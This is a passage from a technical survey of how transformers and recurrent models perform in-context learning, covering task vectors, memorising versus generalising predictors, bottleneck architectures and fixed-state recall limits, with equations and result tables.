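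Dherin and colleagues tested their matrix on a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, with up to 100 calibration queries and 100 new ones. With few calibration queries, the matrix fitted those queries but did badly on new ones. With more, the patched model's outputs on new queries approached those of the model that could see the demonstrations. Linear regression is a favourable case because the right answer is a linear function of the query. A fixed matrix would be subject to the same interference as linear attention on a list of arbitrary pairs.

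## Small transformers trained on tasks with known answers

Nobody can list all the tasks a language model met in training, or calculate the best possible answer to an ordinary prompt, so researchers also train small transformers from scratch on artificial data. For each prompt, the experimenter picks a random rule, such as a set of regression weights, and uses it to generate the prompt. The model is trained to predict each output from what precedes it. The experimenter knows the rule behind every prompt, can calculate the best prediction with a formula, and can be certain that a new task did not appear in training.

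*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg and others, 2022) made linear regression the standard test. Its transformers did about as well as least squares on linear functions that were not in their training data. But every training prompt used a new function, so there was no fixed set of tasks for the model to memorise. Raventós and others (2023) instead trained only on a limited pool of functions drawn beforehand. The size of this pool, called the task diversity, allows a comparison between two ideal predictors.

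The memorising predictor assumes that the prompt comes from one of the $K$ tasks in the pool, with weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$. It gives each task a probability according to how well it fits the demonstrations:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\exp(-E_k/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-E_j/2\sigma^2)}, \qquad E_k = \sum_i (y_i - w_k^\top x_i)^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The probabilities $\alpha_k$ are the Bayesian posterior, and the prediction is the average of the tasks' answers, weighted by $\alpha_k$. The generalising predictor treats every possible weight vector as a candidate, which leads to ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the weights slightly towards zero.

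Suppose the pool contains only the slopes 1 and 3, the noise variance is 0.25, and ten demonstrations with inputs of 1 or −1 lie exactly on a line of slope 2.2. The squared errors total 6.4 for slope 3 and 14.4 for slope 1. The memorising predictor therefore gives slope 3 almost nine million times as much weight as slope 1, and for a query of 10 it predicts 30. Ridge regression (with a standard normal prior on the slope) estimates 2.15 and predicts 21.5. Raventós and others found that transformers behaved like the memorising predictor when the pool was small and like ridge regression when it was large. The result for large pools is surprising because the memorising predictor always has the lowest possible training loss.

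Both predictors need only the two sums used in the least-squares fit, $\sum_i y_i x_i$ and $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, because the remaining term in $E_k$ is the same for every task and cancels. In this setting, task retrieval and task learning therefore use the same compact summary in different ways.

### When a task vector forms

A model can compute such a summary without keeping it in any one place. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, looked for a single vector in small GPT-2-style networks they trained on three families of tasks. The first was linear regression with six input dimensions, and the second applied a sine to the linear function. The third, the token-offset task, turned a number $x$ between 0 and 999 into $ax + b$ modulo 1,000, with three possible values each for $a$ and $b$, giving nine tasks.

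To test for a task vector, they copied the activation at the most recent output, which comes before any query, into a prompt that contained only a placeholder token and a new query. In a three-layer network trained on linear regression, the mean squared error with the inserted vector was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for a random guess. That error was somewhat worse than with ordinary in-context learning, and reaching it required 50 prompts per task. With only one prompt, the inserted vector was no better than chance.

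One attention head in the second layer had a pattern that would suit a running summary. Each output position attended to itself and to the previous output, and each input position attended mainly to the output just before it. The network could update its estimate of the task after every pair and use the latest estimate for the next query.

The summary appeared only under certain conditions. When Yang and colleagues put an arrow token between each input and output, as Hendel and colleagues had done with language models, none of four extraction methods found any task information. Yang and colleagues suspect that a language model gathers task information at the arrow because it has learned from ordinary text what an arrow means, whereas the arrow has no prior meaning for a network trained from scratch.

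Depth also affected whether a single layer held a useful task vector. The three-layer regression model had one in its second layer, but with five or six layers, no single layer gave one. The vector was often clearest after a few demonstrations, just before the model's error stopped falling, and then became less distinct with more demonstrations.

Widening the residual stream from 64 to 256 dimensions weakened the task vector in both regression families and strengthened it in the token-offset task. Yang and colleagues propose that a wider network can approximate least squares in one pass, without storing the weights at an intermediate step. In the token-offset task, the numbers are arbitrary tokens with learned embeddings, which makes such a shortcut harder to find. The network therefore has to store $a$ and $b$, and more dimensions let it store them more cleanly. This explanation is partly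 conjecture, since the experiment measured only whether the inserted vector worked. A wider network could also spread the same summary over several layers, in which case copying one vector would miss most of it.

Restricting attention to the last three, five or seven tokens made task vectors more stable but slightly reduced accuracy. A network that cannot attend to earlier demonstrations must carry their content forward, much like a model with an imposed bottleneck.

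Yang and colleagues also trained transformers directly to form task vectors. At each step they took the activation at a chosen layer, inserted it into a prompt without demonstrations, and added the resulting error to the training loss. In eight-layer networks trained without this added loss, inserted vectors performed almost at chance. With it, they performed nearly as well as ordinary in-context learning, provided that the chosen layer was in the middle or later, and in-context learning itself did not get worse. A transformer can therefore do these tasks through one vector, although ordinary training often leads to a different mechanism.

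On unfamiliar prompts, networks trained with the added loss performed much better than ordinary networks when the token-offset rule changed partway through the prompt, and somewhat better when a square root replaced the sine. But in linear regression they performed worse when the inputs or weights were much larger than in training.

### Hidden states as weighted mixtures

Copying a vector shows whether it works, but not what it encodes. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, used three kinds of sequence for which they could calculate what an ideal predictor believes at every step:

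- **Dice:** a hidden biased die with six faces produces every token independently.
- **Regression:** a hidden vector of six weights produces the outputs, with noise of variance 0.25.
- **Markov chains:** a hidden 6 × 6 table gives the probability of each next token, given the current one.

The dice and Markov sequences have no separate inputs and outputs. Every token is evidence about the task, and the current token serves as the query. The networks had 128-dimensional residual streams, with six layers for dice and Markov chains and 16 for regression.

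Yan and colleagues define a task vector as an average. Let $h_t$ be the hidden state (the residual-stream vector) at position $t$ in a chosen layer, and $\mu_t$ its average over all tasks. The vector for task $k$ is

$$\theta_k = \lim_{t\to\infty}\big(\mathbb{E}[h_t \mid \text{task } k] - \mu_t\big)$$

Each task's vector is the average of its hidden states late in the sequence, where the task is no longer in doubt, minus the average over all tasks. Subtracting the overall average makes the vectors add up to zero, so the vectors for three tasks lie in a plane and form the corners of a triangle.

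Earlier in the sequence the task is still uncertain. If one die shows a six half the time and the other is fair, three sixes in a row make the first die 27 times as likely as the second. Yan and colleagues propose that the hidden state holds these probabilities as the weights of a mixture:

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \alpha_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

where $\alpha_{t,k}$ is the posterior probability of task $k$ and $\nu_{s_t}$ is a vector for the current token. The state starts near the middle of the triangle and moves towards the right corner as evidence comes in.

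They tested this on networks trained on three tasks. At the end of the sequence, the task and the current token together explained at least about 92 per cent of the variation in the hidden states in every layer they report. The mixture weights followed the true posterior closely in all three settings. In a middle layer of the Markov model, weights fitted to the hidden states explained 98 per cent of the variation in the posterior, compared with 16 per cent when random vectors of the same length replaced the task vectors.

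The equation fits less well near the output. In the last two layers of the Markov model, 42 and 51 per cent of the variation that task and token explained came from their interaction, which the equation leaves out. This makes sense because the network must eventually produce a prediction, which in a Markov chain depends on the combination of task and current token.

To test whether the network uses the mixture, Yan and colleagues replaced the task part of the hidden state with a random mixture and compared the output with the prediction that mixture implies. For the Markov model, the KL divergence between the two, which is zero for identical distributions, fell from 0.23 to 0.06. For dice it fell from 0.11 to 0.03, and in regression the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1. Inserting only the vector of the most likely task left a divergence of 0.09 on the Markov chains, so the network combines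 tasks instead of picking one. When they swapped two corners of the triangle and left the plane unchanged, the divergence was 0.14, so the positions of the individual task vectors matter as well as the plane they span.

### Why new tasks need other directions

A point in a triangle can describe any mixture of three known dice, but most dice are not mixtures of those three. A predictor for new dice can use the observed counts. If all dice are equally likely beforehand and face $a$ has come up $n_a$ times in $t$ rolls, the best estimate of its probability is $(n_a + 1)/(t + 6)$. The Markov task has a similar formula that uses counts of token pairs, and regression has the ridge solution.

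Yan and colleagues prove that a network which predicts well on new tasks cannot keep all its hidden states close to a task-vector subspace of much smaller dimension. Let $d_0$ be the number of independent ways in which the correct prediction can change as the task changes slightly, and $k_\star$ the dimension of the subspace. For six-sided dice $d_0 = 5$, because the six probabilities must add up to one. Three task vectors give $k_\star = 2$. The theorem says that, among the tasks near any given one, the largest distance between a hidden state and the subspace is at least

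$$\frac{c - \delta}{L} - \frac{C}{2^{d_0/k_\star} - 1}$$

Here $\delta$ is the network's largest prediction error, $L$ limits how fast its output can change with the hidden state, and $c$ and $C$ are constants that do not depend on the two dimensions. The theorem assumes a long context and a finite set of possible outputs, so it covers dice and Markov chains but does not formally cover regression.

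The proof works by counting how many distinct states fit into the space. If each of five directions has ten distinguishable settings, the network must tell 100,000 predictions apart. A square with 100,000 evenly spaced points needs about 316 along each side. The hidden states occupy a limited region, so on a plane they would have to lie very close together. Because the output cannot change quickly over short distances, the network could not give them clearly different predictions, so it has to use directions outside the plane.

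The formula is too weak to explain the experiments by itself. In the proof, $C$ is an upper limit on the distances between the hidden states, which must be far enough apart to produce the different predictions. For a perfect predictor, $C$ must therefore be at least $8c/L$, so the bound is positive only if $2^{d_0/k_\star}$ exceeds 9, or $d_0/k_\star$ exceeds about 3.2. The ratio is only 2.5 for six-sided dice and three task vectors. The full theorem, which allows other spacings between the tasks, can still give a positive distance whenever $d_0$ is larger than $k_\star$ and the predictions are accurate enough. It does not imply that the extra directions must be at right angles to the plane.

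### Removing one ability at a time

To get both abilities in one network, Yan and colleagues drew 90 per cent of the training sequences from three major tasks and divided the rest among up to 1,024 minor ones. They then tested the networks on new tasks. The plane of the major task vectors explained much of the hidden states on new tasks when there were few minor tasks, but almost nothing when there were many.

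The networks learned this separation, since the hidden states for new tasks started out largely inside the plane and moved out of it during training. The low figure alone would be weak evidence of this, because a random vector in 128 dimensions has on average only 1.6 per cent of its squared length in any given plane.

Yan and colleagues then tested two separate changes to the hidden state. In one, they subtracted the component within the major-task plane. In the other, they subtracted the components along a few directions perpendicular to that plane. They had found these directions by optimisation on held-out data from minor tasks. The table gives the resulting increase in loss as a percentage of the in-context gain, which is the amount by which context normally lowers the loss.

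| Sequences | Plane removed: major tasks | Plane removed: new tasks | Other directions removed: major tasks | Other directions removed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

This result is a double dissociation, because each intervention damages one ability and leaves the other mostly intact. It is stronger evidence than a single selective effect, which might only mean that one ability is more fragile. The figures are averages over middle layers, and the separation disappears near the output.

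A figure above 100 per cent means that the network did worse than with no context. Suppose the loss is 2.0 without context and 1.5 with it, a gain of 0.5. If removing the plane raises the loss to 2.5, the increase is 1.0, or 200 per cent of the gain. This can happen because a damaged hidden state can lead to a confident wrong answer, while a network without context can still make a cautious guess. The intervention may cause this damage because it also subtracts any part of the overall average $\mu_t$ that lies in the plane, which could produce a state that never occurs in normal use.

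The second intervention has a similar weakness, because it subtracted more than the whole component along the chosen directions. An optimiser also chose those directions, and the planted-pathway experiments described earlier suggest caution about directions found this way. However, removing the same number of random directions outside the plane increased the loss on new tasks by only 2 to 3 per cent of the gain. A linear formula could also recover the statistics that a good predictor needs, such as the counts of each face, from the chosen directions.

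These networks thus use a compact summary for new tasks as well. For a die, the summary is six counts, however long the sequence is. Task retrieval and task learning in these networks both resemble a parametric predictor, with their parameters in different subspaces.

### Sequences without a short summary

Yan and colleagues also found a limit to this account. They generated balanced strings of 20 brackets and inserted them one character at a time among random digits, at about a quarter of the positions. A bracket's partner can appear much earlier, so no fixed number of recent tokens is enough to track the structure.

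At points where a distant match mattered, the task and the last three planted brackets explained almost none of the variation in the hidden states. The number of brackets still open left 58 to 84 per cent of the variation unexplained, while the complete sequence of brackets so far left only about 3 per cent. The network had kept the whole bracket history, so no stable average could serve as a task vector. But the earlier results still held in Markov chains where the next token depends on up to ten previous ones.

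A history of 20 brackets fits in one vector because it takes at most 20 bits, but the history grows with the string. The network may also have stored more than it needed. If all balanced strings of 20 brackets are equally likely, the best prediction for the next bracket depends only on the number of open brackets and the position in the string. A network can therefore keep a full record when a much smaller summary would do, so researchers cannot infer from its hidden states how little information the task requires.

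### What decides between retrieval and learning

As the number of minor tasks grew, the predictions of Yan and colleagues' networks shifted from resembling those of the memorising predictor to resembling those of the generalising one. The networks may have lacked the capacity to store so many tasks, or they may have been trained on too few examples of each, because the minor tasks together always made up 10 per cent of the data.

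Yan and colleagues separated these explanations with the Markov task. The change occurred at about 32 minor tasks in a network 32 dimensions wide and at about 390 in one 512 dimensions wide. When each minor task instead had a constant share of the data, about 0.16 per cent, the network continued to use retrieval at every number of minor tasks they could test, up to 256. They conclude that the amount of data per task causes the change and that width only affects the number of tasks at which it occurs.

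The evidence fits this conclusion but covers a limited range. At that share, 1,024 minor tasks would need 160 per cent of the training data. In the closest possible run, each minor task got half the share, and the network switched to learning. Nobody knows whether it would have kept to retrieval with the full share. Width also has a sizeable effect, since a 16-fold increase moved the threshold about 12-fold.

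In-context learning does not require a transformer. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) studies kernel machines on the regression task of Raventós and others. A kernel machine treats the whole prompt as one input and uses a fixed set of features, so training only sets the weight of each feature. It cannot do feature learning, which means developing new internal representations.

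As the number of training prompts increases, these machines go through three phases. They begin by applying the average training task to every query. Next they learn a term that is roughly

$$\Big(\sum_i y_i x_i^\top\Big)x$$

and do well on new tasks. Finally they add more complicated terms, fall back on the training tasks and get worse at new ones. Apart from a scale factor, the term in the middle phase is the linear-attention rule from the start of the previous section, with its fixed-size summary. Turnbull and Simon argue that the generalising solution is a simplified version of the memorising one, so that a model generalises because it has not yet finished fitting its training data. This would explain why transformers often do well on new tasks even though memorising would give a lower training loss. It also agrees with Yan and colleagues' finding that more data per task favours retrieval.

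In this theory, the middle term depends only on the average of the training tasks and their spread in different directions, not directly on their number. Memorising depends on finer details of their distribution. Turnbull and Simon therefore picked four tasks at the corners of a regular tetrahedron in three dimensions, so that their average was zero and their spread was equal in every direction. A network with fixed random features generalised almost perfectly from these four tasks and had not memorised them after a billion prompts.

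They also trained 12-layer transformers, which do learn features, on 256 tasks. They removed the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with a normal one, from one set of tasks, and the transformer trained on that set generalised throughout training. One trained on tasks with reduced kurtosis began to memorise later than one trained on ordinary random tasks. The theory had predicted this order, so it probably describes some of what transformers do, at least in linear regression. The result also means that a shift from generalising to memorising is not evidence of two separate mechanisms inside a model. Evidence of separate mechanisms requires interventions like those of Yan and colleagues.

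The length of the training context can also affect what a model stores in its weights. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, define $\mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$ as the least information about the task that the weights must hold if a model with context size $k$ is to keep its expected error at or below $\rho$. For any longer context $m$, they prove that

$$\mathcal{I}_m(\rho) \le \mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$$

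The theorem holds because a model with the longer context can ignore the extra tokens and do whatever the other model does, so it never needs more information in its weights. It may need less, because the context can supply some of it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a solution that stores less in the weights.

Uzunoglu and colleagues gave small models trained on four synthetic tasks either correct demonstrations or misleading ones, such as one showing that the negation of 0 is 0. On two of the tasks, which involved operations on bits and strings, models trained with more demonstrations followed the misleading ones more often. Arithmetic modulo 10 showed no such trend, and a simple letter-shifting cipher showed a change only at the longest context. In the two affected tasks, gradients during training were also smaller with longer contexts. Uzunoglu and colleagues interpret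 this as a sign that reading the rule from the demonstrations had become the easier solution.

They found related effects in language models. They trained models with 20 to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of books, with context windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Performance on short questions without supporting text peaked at a window of around 2,048 tokens and declined with longer windows. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3 models with eight documents before each question. Models trained with documents on the right subject made better use of helpful documents, but did worse without documents and were more easily misled by wrong ones. These were factual questions, so the results concern reliance on context in general more than inferring a task from demonstrations.

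### From synthetic tasks to language models

The choice of synthetic task partly determines what experimenters find. Dice, Markov chains and linear rules all have a fixed-size summary containing everything the best predictor needs. A well-trained network does not need to keep the individual demonstrations, so finding compact summaries there is not evidence that a language model uses one for a list of arbitrary facts. Synthetic prompts also follow a single format and contain only the task. In the arrow experiment, the same symbol held task information in language models but not in small networks, which shows how much this can matter.

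Ordinary text also does not come with a list of tasks and their frequencies, so there is no true posterior to compare with a language model's hidden states. Yan and colleagues could only look for similar patterns. They tested 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 12 word tasks, such as giving antonyms or translating from English to French. In the middle layers, the subspace of the 12 task vectors explained 51 to 70 per cent of the variation in hidden states on these tasks. The mixture weights identified the right task among five no better than chance after one demonstration, but at least 97 per cent of the time after four.

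For comparison, Yan and colleagues used odd tasks such as giving a word's first letter or writing the word twice. In 11 of the 12 models, the subspace explained at most 12 per cent of the variation on these tasks. In Gemma-3-4B, the subspace explained 41 per cent, but it explained almost as much for ordinary prose with no task.

The low figures for odd tasks do not show that the models were learning them from scratch, because the subspace came from 12 particular tasks, and a familiar task outside that set could also lie largely outside the subspace. The task of giving a word's first letter, for example, probably appears many times in a language model's training data. Yan and colleagues did not intervene on any of these models, so we also don't know whether the models used the directions in question.

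Yan and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 first-person statements typical of one of three personas, such as a psychopath or someone interested in science, and asked it for another statement. With statements from the psychopathy set, the mixture weight on that persona rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.60 after 16 and 0.95 after 128. They treat the weight as the model's belief about the persona and present the result as qualitative evidence that the weight behaves like a posterior.

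The slow rise is hard to reconcile with a true posterior. If each statement were only twice as likely under the right persona as under either of the others, 16 statements would give odds of 65,536 to one in its favor over each of them. The vectors came from contexts of 128 statements, so a weight near one is expected at that length. When Yan and colleagues mixed statements from two personas, each persona's weight rose almost in proportion to its share. With 24 statements from one persona and 8 from the other, a predictor built to assume a single speaker would be nearly certain of the first. The weights look more like an average of the statements in the prompt. An average is also a compact summary, but it differs from the posterior that the small networks tracked.

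## Models forced to compress the demonstrations

Researchers can also build a model in which the demonstrations can affect the answer only through a short vector, and compare it with an ordinary transformer trained on the same tasks. If comparing the query directly with the demonstrations causes poor generalisation, the constrained model should generalise better than the transformer, though it should do worse on tasks that need the individual demonstrations.

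Such models are older than the interest in language models. A conditional neural process (Garnelo and others, 2018) encodes each demonstration separately, averages the codes into one vector, and passes this vector to a second network together with the query. For the earlier example of a line through the origin, the code $(xy, x^2)$ would be enough. Neural processes, from the same year, use a distribution over vectors $z$ instead of a single vector:

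$$p(y \mid x, S) = \int p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid S)\, dz$$

The model can then express doubt about the task when it has few demonstrations.

In their 2024 study of latent variables, Mittal and colleagues imposed a similar bottleneck on a transformer. Their explicit model has two parts. A four-layer transformer reads the demonstrations and outputs a vector of 256 numbers, and a second network receives only this vector and the query. The second network was either another four-layer transformer or an MLP with three hidden layers. The implicit model is an ordinary eight-layer transformer whose query can attend to every demonstration. They matched the parameter counts and trained all the models from scratch, with 16 to 128 demonstrations per prompt, on several kinds of task:

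- **Regression:** linear functions, sums of sine waves, small neural networks with random weights, Gaussian processes, and the voltage of a simulated neuron.
- **Classification:** two classes, separated by a straight line or by the output of a small neural network.
- **Raven's matrices:** a puzzle from IQ tests, in which the model reads two rows of a grid and completes the third by the same rule.
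- **Alchemy:** a game in which potions transform stones. The rules have three parts, which combine into 167,424 possible environments.
- **Gene targeting:** real data from experiments that disabled one or two genes. The model predicts half of a cell's 5,000 gene-activity values from other cells in the same experiment.

For regression and classification, the out-of-distribution test used queries with three times the standard deviation of those in training, but kept the demonstrations in the range seen in training. For the other three tasks, the test used new combinations of familiar parts, such as two genes that no training experiment had disabled together.

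All the models were accurate on familiar prompts, and the implicit model was usually slightly better. In regression, every model did much worse on the wider range of queries, though the implicit model lost slightly less accuracy. In classification and the three reasoning tasks, all the models generalised fairly well to unfamiliar prompts, with little difference between them.

The bottleneck was sometimes loose. In the linear task, which had one input dimension, 128 demonstrations contain only 256 numbers, so the vector had room for the whole prompt. There the design only forced the model to process the demonstrations without the query. But Mittal and colleagues also ran linear regression with 100 input dimensions and about 100 demonstrations, or some 10,000 numbers per prompt. The implicit model still generalised better, so a loose bottleneck does not fully explain the lack of benefit.

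### What the bottleneck contained

Mittal and colleagues tested whether the explicit models had failed because their vectors did not describe the task. They trained a linear readout to recover the true task variable, such as the slope, from each 256-number vector. The readout was accurate in most tasks, although training had not rewarded the models for encoding that variable.

The readout was less accurate for classification, where more demonstrations are needed to locate the boundary, and for regression on small neural networks. It could hardly have succeeded on the networks, because swapping two hidden units along with their weights doesn't change the function a network computes. Since no number of demonstrations can reveal the original order of the units, a vector might describe the function perfectly without allowing anyone to recover the original weights.

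A readout also does not show that the model uses what it finds, so Mittal and colleagues intervened on the bottleneck in Alchemy. They took two environments that differed in one part of the rules and copied a 10-dimensional subspace of the vector from one run to the other. They then checked whether the answer changed to the one that the altered rules would give. Since a change of rules often leaves the answer the same, they corrected for this:

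$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

If the old answer would be right 60 per cent of the time and the patched model is right 90 per cent, the relative accuracy is 0.75. The intervention worked in the explicit model, including on pairs of environments that were not used to find the subspace. The same kind of search failed in the implicit model, but this is not strong evidence that the model lacks a summary, because an ordinary transformer can spread one over many layers and positions.

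### Why the correct summary did not help

Mittal and colleagues then looked for the weak part of the explicit model. They added a loss that trained the vector to encode the true task variable, but this helped only on Raven's matrices, and only slightly. When they replaced the second network with the true prediction function, generalisation improved greatly, and the model solved most of the tasks they tried. In linear regression, for example, this oracle version converted the vector into a slope and multiplied it by the query.

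In the notation $f(x; A(S))$, the summary $A$ was good and the learned function $f$ caused the failure. This was almost inevitable in the regression tasks, because the demonstrations given to $A$ came from the same distribution as in training. A small error in the slope does matter more for distant queries. If the queries are three times as large, the squared error is nine times as large, even with a perfect $f$. The rest of the deterioration has to come from $f$.

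A learned $f$ would struggle because it has to multiply the slope $w$ by the query $x$, and standard networks only approximate multiplication over the range of their training data. One of the two versions of $f$ was a ReLU network, whose hidden units output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs. Far enough from zero, the output of such a network changes with $x$ at a rate that does not depend on $w$, so its predictions for slopes of 1 and 3 would eventually form parallel lines. Queries at three times the usual spread may not be far enough from zero for the full effect, but the error grows as queries move farther out.

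The oracle did not help with regression on small neural networks. In that task, the vector had to supply all the weights of a network with 64 hidden units, which Mittal and colleagues conjecture are too hard to infer from the demonstrations. A model can avoid inferring the weights by comparing the query with nearby demonstrations.

These results count against the belief that transformers generalise poorly because they compare queries with demonstrations. Preventing that comparison did not improve generalisation, and models with a correct summary of the demonstrations failed in much the same way. The experiment does not identify why the implicit model failed, since that model may have used comparison, a summary or both. It does show that a compact summary is not enough for good generalisation unless the function that applies it also extrapolates.

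### Models that output the parameters

The oracle arrangement is useful in its own right when the form of the function is known. Mittal, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Parametric Inference*, trained transformers to read a set of demonstrations and output the function's parameters. Some models gave a single best estimate, while others gave a distribution over parameters. To predict with a distribution, one draws several samples from it and averages their predictions. In theory the exact distribution gives the best predictions, but a network can only approximate it.

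| Method | Squared error: linear functions, 100 inputs | Squared error: small neural networks, 25 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 105.4 | 428.9 |
| Single estimate | 28.1 | 96.9 |
| Gaussian distribution, fitted to true parameters | 25.5 | 276.2 |
| Diffusion model, fitted to true parameters | 22.9 | 300.4 |
| Gaussian distribution, fitted through the likelihood | 28.5 | 101.8 |
| Ordinary optimisation for each dataset | 25.1 | 96.8 |
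| Exact distribution | 14.5 | not available |

Single estimates generally did better than distributions across the problems, although distributions were competitive in some low-dimensional ones. In the table, the better choice depends on the function. For linear functions, two of the distributions beat the single estimate. For neural networks, the methods that learned from examples of true parameters did very badly.

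The interchangeable hidden units probably explain some of this. The function $|x|$ is the sum of two ReLU units with input weights 1 and −1, in either order. A method that averages the two orders gets the weights 0 and 0, and its function is zero everywhere. But this averaging cannot explain everything, because a diffusion model can represent the two orders as separate possibilities, and it did no better than the Gaussian.

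The single estimate for neural networks is also relevant to the failed oracle test, because it shows that a transformer can infer a network's weights from demonstrations. The transformer produced weights in one pass that predicted about as well as weights from ordinary optimisation. But the two studies used different networks and numbers of inputs, so the earlier conjecture about the task in the oracle test could still be correct.

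### Separate spaces for tasks and samples

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, reached a more favourable result with a different bottleneck. Their model, CoQE, encodes the demonstrations as a task vector $\omega(S)$ and the query as a separate vector $\phi(x)$. The prediction is the inner product of the two:

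$$\hat y = \omega(S)^\top \phi(x)$$

Chen and colleagues compared CoQE with a small transformer on linear functions of ten variables. In one test, adapted from Mittal and colleagues, the queries had three times the training spread. CoQE had a substantially lower error on this test and under three other changes to the inputs or weights. Chen and colleagues conclude that adding a task variable is not enough unless the architecture uses it properly.

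The two studies' results are more compatible than they seem. The inner product builds the final multiplication into the model, and for a linear function that multiplication is most of what the oracle supplied. CoQE's advantage therefore supports the diagnosis that the learned $f$ was the weak part. CoQE's extrapolation must also be limited, because a normalisation step inside the query encoder keeps $\phi(x)$ bounded, while a linear function is unbounded.

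Chen and colleagues also prove that softmax attention cannot in general take this inner-product form. In the proof, a single demonstration leads to the output

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{1 + t\,e^{-ax}}$$

where $t$ depends on the demonstration and $a$ is constant. As with the exponentials discussed earlier, no finite list of features of $x$ can produce these curves for every value of $t$. However, $t$ is itself a perfect summary that consists of one number, and anyone who knows it can compute the answer for every query. The theorem excludes a summary that acts linearly on fixed features of the query. It does not exclude a compact summary with a non-linear $f$.

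Chen and colleagues also wanted to stop in-context learning from competing with the recall of labels learned in training. The separate encoders alone did not achieve this in a test on images of handwritten characters. In-context accuracy was 55 per cent, where chance is 50, while recall from the weights was almost perfect. The model did well at both, with 91 and 89 per cent, only after they added noise during training. They say the main limitation is that the evidence comes from synthetic tasks with a single-valued answer and a clear division between context and query.

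If a model with a forced bottleneck performs a task, then a transformer can do that task through a summary of that size, because the information had no other route. An ordinary transformer has other routes, and training can lead it to use any of them, as the small networks trained with and without a task-vector loss showed. Poor results with a bottleneck are also hard to interpret, because the bottleneck changes more than the size of the summary. In the explicit model, for example, the query passes through only half of the layers.

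### Models whose memory has a fixed size

Recurrent networks read one token at a time and keep only a fixed-size state $s_t = u(s_{t-1}, x_t)$. State-space models such as Mamba and the recurrent versions of linear attention are modern examples. If the query comes last, the state just before it has a fixed size and cannot depend on the query, so it meets both requirements for $A(S)$. Any in-context learning in such a model therefore goes through a fixed-size summary of the demonstrations, although that summary may be large.

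Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, studied the limits of these models with the task of copying a random string. By a counting argument like the one given earlier for arbitrary lists, a model whose state can take $|\mathcal{S}|$ values makes an error on a string of $L$ letters with probability

$$\text{error} > 1 - \frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{D^L}$$

where $D$ is the size of the alphabet. With 26 letters, a state of 1,000 bits must fail on more than half of all strings of 213 letters. At 220 letters its chance of success is below one in ten billion. A two-layer transformer can copy far longer strings by finding the previous occurrence of the last few letters and repeating the letter that followed. It doesn't escape the cost, because its store of keys and values grows with the string.

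In experiments, the recurrent models failed long before this limit. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and a Mamba model, each with about 160 million parameters, to copy strings of up to 50 letters, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters. A random string of 100 letters contains 470 bits, far fewer than the 32,000 bits in a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers. Mamba had learned a way of copying that worked only at the lengths it was trained on. The transformers' accuracy fell more slowly, and one with a position encoding designed for the task was almost perfect at 1,000 letters.

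The order of the prompt matters as much as its length. In one test, the model read a string, then a short sequence from it, and had to give the letters that came next in the string. Recurrent models trained on strings of up to 30 tokens did poorly on longer ones. When the short sequence came first, they handled longer strings perfectly, because they could look for the match and ignore everything else. A model that reads the query first can keep a very small summary, but in-context learning usually puts the query last, so the summary has to work for any query.

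Pretrained models showed a similar gap. Jelassi and colleagues gave them a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one person's number. When the list had about 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

### Limits of memory and limits of training

Comparisons between whole architectures do not reveal which component matters. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, therefore compared small recurrent layers that all had a state of 1,024 numbers. The task was to recall values from a list of 32 random key-value pairs. One of the layers used the delta rule,

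$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t\,(S_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top$$

which is a gradient step on the newest pair. Unlike plain linear attention, the delta rule first subtracts what the state already returns for the key, so with $\beta_t = 1$ and a key of length one, the state returns exactly $v_t$ afterwards. This reduces the interference between stored pairs.

The largest improvement came from a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it and adds nothing to the state. It raised accuracy from 52 to 98 per cent in a delta-rule layer with gradual forgetting, and from 15 to 59 per cent in a version of Mamba-2. The convolution can bring a key and its value together before the layer writes them to its state. Part of the gain depended on the training settings, since a better learning rate alone raised the delta-rule layer's accuracy to 87 per cent without the convolution.

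Boesch and Wee also placed only four pairs, far too few to fill the state, at the start of a prompt, followed by distracting tokens and then the query. The recurrent models stayed at chance, about 2 per cent, even on the shortest prompts of 64 tokens. When training began with short gaps between the list and the query and gradually lengthened them, the same architecture reached 100 per cent. This curriculum succeeded in seven of ten training runs, compared with one in ten without it. These models are very small, but the result shows that a model that fails at recall may still have the capacity for it.

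### In-context regression and lower bounds

Linear regression, which needs only a few running sums, should suit a recurrent model better. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) compares the simplest one-layer versions of each architecture on this task. For both, the best possible total excess squared error over the $T$ steps of a prompt grows as $\sqrt{T}$, but the state-space model's total is lower by a constant factor. Both can do better with normalisation or more layers.

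They then changed the task so that a summary of the regression weights was no longer enough. Each input came with one of $R$ keys, and the next output depended on the last input with the same key. The model still had to estimate one set of weights, but it also had to look up a particular past input. Arda and colleagues prove that two layers of softmax attention can do this with a width that grows only as $\log R$. The state-space models in their analysis need at least on the order of $R/\log R$ state values.

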